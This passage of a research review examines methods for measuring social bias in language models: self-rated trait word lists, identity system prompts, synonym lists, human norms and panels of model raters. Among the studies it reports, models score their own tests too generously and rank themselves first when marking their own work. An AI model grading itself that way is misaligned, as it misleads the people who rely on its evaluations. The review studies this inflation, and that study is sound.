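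Keeping the selection data apart from the test data fixes ordinary double dipping, but not what Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, calls "construct circularity". Alam examined a method meant to find the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) responsible for social bias in a language model. The method prompts the model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, labels each answer fair or unfair, and finds the heads that score highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones. It then switches those heads off and counts the unfair answers again.

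The researchers who developed the method chose the heads and tested the result on separate questions. But the same kind of label defined unfairness at both stages, so any fault in the label affected both. Alam found such a fault in his own version of the labels. In 59 of 60 answers to a prompt that asked for one short sentence, the label "unfair" matched the presence of a group's name. Nobody could tell from these data whether a head responded to unfairness or just to the mention of a group, and new questions with the same labels wouldn't settle it. Alam credits Yang and colleagues with spotting a similar problem in 2023. They had chosen heads using one bias measure, so they checked the result with another.

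When a model rates the words for its own test, having it rate the chosen words again catches those that passed the cutoff by luck. But neither new ratings nor averaging can remove a consistent error, such as always rating "gentle" too low. The process is less circular than in Alam's case, because the rating prompt doesn't mention the groups and the model doesn't rate words in the association test. Using word lists based on ratings from people or other models would reduce the circularity further.

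### Models that write or mark their own tests

No study in this area has measured how much self-rated word lists inflate a bias score, but two have measured what happens when models create their own ability tests. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write mathematics and general knowledge tests, including the answer keys. They scored each model on its own test and on one made by people, relative to the average score of all seven models, which was set to 1. On average, writing the test raised a model's relative score by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge.

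The researchers then tested three possible causes separately. Having a model reword human questions in its own style raised its relative score in mathematics by 0.021, and using questions on subjects it chose raised it by 0.025. Keeping the human questions but using the model's own answer key raised it by 0.092. A model often repeats its answer-key mistakes when it takes the test, and so gets credit for wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in general knowledge to the answer keys. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. That sum is larger than the total bias, so the causes must overlap.

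When a model rates the trait words used to test it, it supplies the list of which words are positive and which are negative. This list resembles an answer key, but a mathematics problem has a correct answer regardless of the model's output, so a wrong label is plainly an error, whereas whether "meek" is positive depends on whose judgment the researcher wants to measure.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of marking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. When a separate program marked the translations, models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on texts by the other two. When each model also marked the translations of its own texts, this advantage grew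 to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and all three ranked themselves first on average.

The researchers link the effect to languages that models know less well, where each model tends to repeat its own narrow set of phrases. In a second experiment, on open-ended questions, they describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but in both languages GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others ranked it, about the same as in Bemba. Working in English may therefore reduce this bias for some models without removing it for all.

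### Using a model's ratings as the outcome

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, used a model's ratings as an outcome. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, how American society views various groups, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The study covered 87 social categories, such as nurses, Hindus and unemployed people, using 1,366 terms for them. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would think describe each group.

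The researchers used published dictionaries to sort these characteristics by warmth and competence. They recorded whether the words were favourable, such as "friendly" rather than "unfriendly" for warmth, and what share of the words concerned each quality at all. Then they tested how well these measures predicted the model's 1-to-5 ratings. Favourableness alone explained 14% of the variance. Adding the share of words about each quality raised this to 20%, and adding the interaction between the two raised it to 32%.

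The same model produced both the ratings and the characteristics, so a shared error could have made them agree. For example, if the model had learned to be polite about a stigmatised group, it might have rated the group higher and listed kinder traits. The dictionaries limit this circularity because the model didn't decide which of its words were favourable.

Nicolas and Caliskan also collected ratings from people. The same three analyses of the model's characteristics explained 17%, 23% and 32% of the variance in the human ratings. If shared errors were the main reason for the first result, the characteristics should have predicted the model's own ratings better than they predicted people's, but they didn't. The comparison isn't exact, because people rated fewer terms and each human score averaged about 11 answers, while each model score was a single whole number. Averages are easier to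 predict, which could have concealed some circularity.

The researchers also had to leave Black people out of their ChatGPT analyses, because the model returned only warnings when asked to describe them. A model's safety training can thus determine which groups a study covers, as well as which trait words pass a cutoff.

The rating question was about society's views, although the article calls the answers the model's "internal" valence. A model could accurately report that Americans look down on a group without treating that group any worse itself. Asking for the model's own view might produce different ratings or more refusals.

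### A model scoring its own survey answers

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested self-rating more directly, using synthetic surveys in which language models act as respondents. In such surveys, a model often writes an answer in words, and the same model then converts it to a number. The paper compares this to asking students to grade their own exams.

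Vera Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers to survey questions about topics such as satisfaction and trust. The answers covered 69 test cases in five writing styles, and each prompt specified a level to express on a scale from 1 to 5. The same model then rated every answer without being given the intended level. As an independent method, he used an embedding model, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. He used it to compare each answer with five sample statements, one for each point on the scale, and calculated a rating from the similarities. He later added GPT-4o as a third rater to see whether another language model would behave like the one that wrote the answers.

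| Rater | Matched the intended rating | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rating its own answers | 73% | −0.23 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o, rating Claude's answers | 75% | −0.15 | 0.229 |
| Embedding method | 50% | +0.08 | 0.870 |

Claude rated its own answers slightly too low, whereas one would expect a model to rate its own work too high. Its errors varied about a quarter as much as those of the embedding method. This low variation isn't specific to self-rating, since GPT-4o's errors varied almost as little (the ratio of the two variances is 0.93), and it gave the same rating as Claude to 86% of the answers. At most, the 0.08-point difference in average error might be specific to a model rating its own writing.

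Vera Pichardo concludes that ratings from language models look more precise than they should. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the embedding method is less accurate. The table shows the variance of errors, which should be small for a good rater. The embedding method also did worse on answers written by people, matching 65% of a researcher's ratings, compared with 87% for Claude. An independent rater can reveal shared errors only if its own errors are small enough not to hide them.

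The study has one writer and one alternative language model, and its texts are much longer than single trait words, but its design would still suit self-rated norms. A researcher could build three pairs of lists, using ratings from the tested model, a different model and people, then score the same association test with each pair. If only the tested model's lists give a different score, the difference is specific to self-rating. If both models' lists give different scores from the human ones, using another language model as the rater won't solve the problem.

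### When the model's own ratings are the right standard

Circularity is a fault only if the standard was supposed to be independent of the model. If a researcher wants to know whether a model links a group with traits the model rates as good, the model's own ratings are the right standard, and using human norms would test something else. In the first example, the model rates six traits as clearly good and links five of them to group A, so the score of 0.33 is correct by the model's ratings. The score of 0 is also correct by a human standard that counts all ten traits as good. A researcher makes a mistake if she obtains 0.33 from the model's ratings and reports that the model favours group A by ordinary human standards.

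Psychologists have had a similar argument about the Implicit Association Test. Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, argued that the test picks up "extrapersonal" associations, which people know about but which play no part in their own attitudes. A person might know that society portrays a minority badly without disliking its members. To reduce the influence of these associations, Olson and Fazio designed a personalised version of the test, which asks people to sort words by what they like and don't like instead of by what is pleasant and unpleasant. Other psychologists reply that an association absorbed from the surrounding culture is still a person's own if it affects how they think and act.

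Self-rated norms have a similar purpose, since they replace a general standard of what is good with the standard of whoever takes the test. For this defence to work, the ratings must reflect the model's own standard, not a conventional answer learned from its training data. The result should also hold when the researcher rewords the prompt or moves the cutoff a little. The 0.33 in the example does not meet this requirement, because it disappears when the cutoff is lowered by a quarter of a point.

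The personalised test also made people more likely to judge the groups openly, for example by sorting Black and white faces according to whether they liked them instead of following the sorting rules. *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test Increases Explicit Evaluation of Target Concepts* reports this effect from a large study of 58 topics and six smaller studies, with 15,667 participants in total. The same could happen with a language model if the association prompt asked which words it likes. Collecting the ratings in separate sessions that don't mention the groups avoids giving the model that cue.

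## Bias tests that took their word lists from other sources

Most researchers who test language models for bias choose the words themselves, take them from human norms, ask a model to write new ones or look up opposites in a thesaurus. They don't have the tested model rate the words. Their studies show when changing the word list affects the result.

### Extreme words chosen by the researchers

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji) tested whether models favour themselves over their rivals. It used words chosen for being extremely positive ("pleasant", "love", "peace", "good", "wonderful", "joy", "success" and "smart") or extremely negative ("unpleasant", "hate", "war", "bad", "terrible", "agony", "failure" and "dumb"). Hardly anyone would rate a word like "love" as negative, so it makes little difference who rates it.

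The researchers used these 16 words in a word-association test with two models' names as the targets. They then calculated the share of words that the tested model paired in its own favour, meaning a good word with its own name or a bad word with its rival's. A share of 50% shows no preference.

On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired 98.4% of the words in its own favour when the rival was Gemini. Through the API, the share was only 52.7%, which was not significantly different from chance. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The website's system prompt apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, but a model used through the API gets no such information unless the researcher adds it. So they added one sentence that gave the model either its real identity or a false one,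 and ran 240 queries with each.

| Identity in the system prompt | Words paired in GPT's favour | Equivalent bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 0.05 |
| ChatGPT | 94.3% | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 0.2% | −1.00 |

The word list can't explain these changes, because it was the same each time. Lehr and colleagues also repeated the test with words that people might use to judge an AI model, such as "accurate", "reliable" and "helpful". The bad words were their direct opposites, such as "inaccurate", so nobody needed ratings to sort them. GPT-4o paired 99.4% of these words in GPT's favour as ChatGPT and none of them as Gemini.

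The list made more difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the system prompt falsely identified the model as ChatGPT, it paired 55.6% of the original words in Gemini's favour, which is close to chance. With the new words, it paired 29.2% that way, a clear preference for GPT. Three rewordings of the instructions with the original words gave 43% to 45%, so the wording of the instructions probably accounts for only part of the difference. A researcher might have concluded that the false identity removed Gemini's preference or that it reversed it, depending on the list used.

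Extreme words can push scores so close to the end of the scale that the test can't distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. Many of them also don't describe character, so a model that writes "Gemini" after "war" has not necessarily linked Gemini with any particular fault.

### Recording the system prompt for ratings

Lehr and colleagues did not ask the models to rate the words, so their study doesn't show whether a system prompt changes valence ratings. Ratings of "honest" and "cruel" would probably stay much the same, but a model whose system prompt says it is an AI assistant might rate "obedient" or "artificial" more positively. The risk of such a shift is greater if the researcher also has the model rate the target words, since its rating of "GPT" could depend heavily on which model it identifies as.

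Researchers should therefore record the exact system prompt used for the ratings, or note that there was none, and keep it the same in the bias test. A researcher who collected ratings on a website and ran the test through an API would break this rule without noticing.

A report needs to give the exact wording of an identity prompt, rather than a summary such as "we gave the model an identity", because small changes in wording can matter. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o in three different ways that it was not Gemini, and it paired 77.1%, 37.8% and 81.6% of the words in GPT's favour. Asking for neutrality can also lead to refusals. When they told GPT-4o who it was and asked it to be neutral, it refused the task 91 times across the two identities, compared with no refusals without that instruction. It still showed a strong preference for itself as ChatGPT (85.5%).

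### Synonyms written by a model

Bai and colleagues tested all eight models, including GPT-4, on a variant that replaced the attribute words with synonyms from GPT-4.

Having GPT-4 replace the words with synonyms gave it less influence over the test than using its own ratings of the words would. GPT-4 chose the synonyms, but each one stayed in the same category as the word it replaced, so GPT-4 never decided which words were positive. With the new words, its average bias score fell from 0.390 to 0.365. The averages for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet fell by similar amounts (0.412 to 0.385 and 0.393 to 0.373), so there is no sign that choosing the words affected GPT-4's average differently from the other models' averages.

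Like GPT-4, two Claude models scored much lower on the gender-career test with the synonyms. Claude 3 Opus fell from 0.945 to 0.618 and Claude 3 Sonnet from 0.878 to 0.402.

In a rough comparison based on the results in Bai and colleagues' supplement, changing the words affected GPT-4's scores more than changing the instructions did. Across 20 stereotypes, synonyms moved the score by an average of 0.18 in either direction, while two rewordings of the instructions moved it by 0.10 and 0.13. (These figures leave out one stereotype, about Arab and Muslim names, because GPT-4's original score of exactly −1 seems to come from only a few answers.) Some of the movement is random, since many of the scores have wide confidence intervals. The larger effect of the new words is hard to see in the overall average because the rises and falls largely cancel out.

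Having models rate both the original words and the synonyms would help explain the changes. If the synonyms for "terrible" and "awful" were milder, that could explain a lower score. If they were equally strong but rarer, familiarity would be a more likely cause.

### Trait words rated by people

The GRAS benchmark, introduced in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tests whether models that read images attribute different traits to people of different genders, races, ages and skin tones. It pairs 5,010 photographs of faces with questions about 100 traits, each worded five ways, for about 2.5 million questions per model. It measures how likely each model is to answer "Yes".

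The valence ratings came from a list of English trait words, rated by English-speaking people, that Britz and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers set the cutoffs by rank. The last positive words to qualify were "brave" and "capable", at 2.03, and the last negative word was "merciless", at −1.81. The positive list averages 2.23 and the negative list −2.17, so they are almost equally strong, although choosing by rank doesn't guarantee this.

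The researchers excluded ten words that a model might judge from a photograph: "angry", "aggressive", "short-tempered", "hot-tempered", "mean", "beautiful", "cheerful", "joyful", "happy" and "hopeful". A scowl can make someone look aggressive, and "beautiful" describes a face directly. If one group's photographs contained more scowls, a model could call that group aggressive more often without relying on a stereotype.

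Deciding which words to exclude still took judgment. "Violent", "friendly" and "appealing" stayed on the lists, though these traits seem about as visible in a photograph as some of the excluded ones. The photographs had no labels for facial expression, so the researchers couldn't check whether smiles affected the answers about "friendly".

Using human ratings kept the tested models from deciding which traits were positive. The researchers counted a trait towards a group if, in at least one wording, the model's average probability of "Yes" for that group was higher than its overall average. For Microsoft's Phi-4, this was true of 44% of the positive traits for women and 34% for men, but 0% of the negative traits for women and 98% for men. A test with only positive traits would therefore have missed most of the difference between the sexes.

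### When adding negative traits removes the bias

Adding negative traits can also have the opposite effect. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan studied masked language models, an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words. They hid the gendered word in sentences like "my father is a cautious person" and measured how likely the models were to fill the gap with each word from 94 pairs of male and female words.

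Some of these words are more common than others, whatever the trait. To allow for this, the researchers also hid the trait and compared the two probabilities:

association = log(probability of the gendered word with the trait visible / probability with the trait hidden)

The bias score is the difference between the male and female associations, estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between sentences and between trait words. A negative score means the language model links the traits more with women.

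The main experiments used only positive traits. In a further experiment, the researchers added negative traits and tested RoBERTa-large, the most biased of their seven models. They found the negative traits by looking up opposites or took them from an established list of personality words. They reversed the sign of the association for each negative trait, so that linking "anxious" with women counted against women. The table shows five of the nine groups of traits.

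| Traits | Positive only | Positive and negative |
|---|---|---|
| Serenity | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| Extroversion | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Resourcefulness | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| Emotional stability | −0.17 | 0.19 |

Seven of the nine trait groups showed a small or medium bias in favour of women when the test used only positive traits. Only resourcefulness showed such a bias when the same model was tested with both positive and negative traits, so whether the model appeared biased depended on the choice of words.

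Suppose a model links "calm" and "anxious" equally strongly with women, giving each a score of −0.5. A test with only "calm" would seem to show that the model favours women. Reversing the sign for "anxious", an unfavourable trait, changes its score to 0.5, so the average is zero. The model links both traits with women but doesn't treat women more favourably overall. The word-association score cancels out a general preference for one name in a similar way.

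Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan suggest that word frequency partly explains these results. Their method gives more weight to sentences that the model scores as more natural. In the groups where the bias disappeared, these were mostly the sentences with negative traits, perhaps because news articles made up about half of RoBERTa's training text. For resourcefulness, the positive sentences scored as more natural, and some of the bias remained. This is another reason to match positive and negative words on frequency, because otherwise one half of the list can dominate the result.

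The better analysis depends on the question. A researcher testing whether a model describes women more favourably than men needs both kinds of trait. An employer who wants to know whether a model links "confident" with men should look at the individual words, because an average over the list could hide that association.

### Why a panel of models can share an error

Another alternative to self-rated norms is to average ratings from several models. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, examined what such a panel can and can't correct. They had nine models from three companies rate how much generative AI could speed up 44 work tasks in each of 25 groups of occupations. These ratings have little to do with trait words, but the same reasoning about errors applies. In simplified form, each rating is the sum of four parts:

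rating = correct value + error shared by all models + error typical of that model + error specific to that model and item

Averaging reduces the last two parts because they differ from model to model. A single model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of all nine had 0.96. But the shared error is the same in every rating, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Comparing the models can't reveal it either, since they would agree just as closely on a shared mistake as on the correct value. The reliability of 0.96 therefore only reflects errors on which the models differ.

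In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how people would rate "obedient" on a scale from −3 to 3, and the correct answer is 0.6. Nine models share an error of 1 point upward, perhaps because their developers trained them to follow instructions. Each model also has its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The average will be about 1.6, with a standard error of 0.6/√9, or 0.2. The word seems to be safely above a cutoff of 1, although its correct rating is below it. Adding more models with the same shared error would shrink the standard error but leave the average about 1 point too high.

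Henseke and colleagues found that different versions of Google's models disagreed about as much as models from different companies did (reliabilities of 0.745 and 0.756). A panel with one recent model from each company leaves out the disagreement between versions, so it could make the ratings look more stable than they are.

Another reason to choose words by rank is that the nine models agreed more on rankings than on exact scores. Correlations between their rankings were between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

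A panel may help less with valence than with work tasks, because models already agree closely on the valence of most words. It mainly removes errors specific to one model, which are probably small, and leaves any errors the models share. It also replaces the tested model's own ratings, which is a drawback if the researcher wants to study those ratings.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
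|---|---|---|
| Human norms | Free if a published table covers the words; otherwise the cost of a survey | They reflect one group of people and may differ from the model's own standard |
| Several other models as raters | One set of ratings per model | Averaging can't remove errors that all the models share |
| Lists fixed in advance | Some planning | A poor list stays poor |
| Scores under several lists and cutoffs | Little, if the test includes every candidate word | The result may be a wide range, and the lists may share a fault |

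Human norms are the only remedy in the table that can reveal an error shared by all models, provided the raters didn't use chatbots. They are also inexpensive for short lists; the survey by Martínez and colleagues cost $48. But people disagree too, and the GRAS researchers warn that their English-speaking raters may not represent how other cultures understand the same traits.

Fixing the lists in advance stops a researcher from trying different cutoffs until she gets the score she wants, but it doesn't correct an unlucky or badly designed list. The list in the earlier example would have created the same bias of 0.33 even if the researcher had chosen the cutoff months before the test.

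Reporting several scores shows readers how much the list matters. Henseke and colleagues repeated their whole analysis with each model's ratings. After 2022, hourly pay in jobs more exposed to AI fell by about 2% relative to pay in less exposed jobs, whichever model supplied the ratings. The results for online job adverts varied much more between models. After the researchers accounted for remote work, seven models' ratings linked exposure to AI with significantly more adverts, while the other two gave small negative estimates. A study that used only one model could have reported a clear increase or no relationship.

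They also combined the nine results using a formula that Donald Rubin developed for missing data. For *m* lists, it gives:

total variance = average variance within lists + (1 + 1/m) × variance between lists

Suppose three word lists give bias scores of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.03. The average is 0.25. The variance within lists is 0.03², or 0.0009, and the variance between them is 0.0225. The total variance is 0.0009 + 4/3 × 0.0225 = 0.0309, so the standard error of the average is 0.18. Running more iterations would barely reduce it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of list. Henseke and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, since their models were not a random sample of all possible raters. Word lists are not a random sample either, so the individual scores should appear beside the average.

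If the association test includes every candidate word, the researcher can score the same answers with several lists and cutoffs without running more queries. But the words in a prompt may influence one another, so it is worth running the test again with only the words on the main list.

A researcher who tests a model with several word lists should report all the scores and not call the model biased just because one of them is significant. The GRAS score has a similar problem with question wordings, because it counts a trait as biased if any of five wordings gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the five tests were independent, a model with no bias would still be counted as biased on about 23% of the traits (1 − 0.95⁵). The actual figure is probably lower because the wordings are similar. These false positives make little difference to the five models in the study, which scored between 98 and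 100 out of 100, but applying the same rule to several word lists could make a nearly neutral model look biased.
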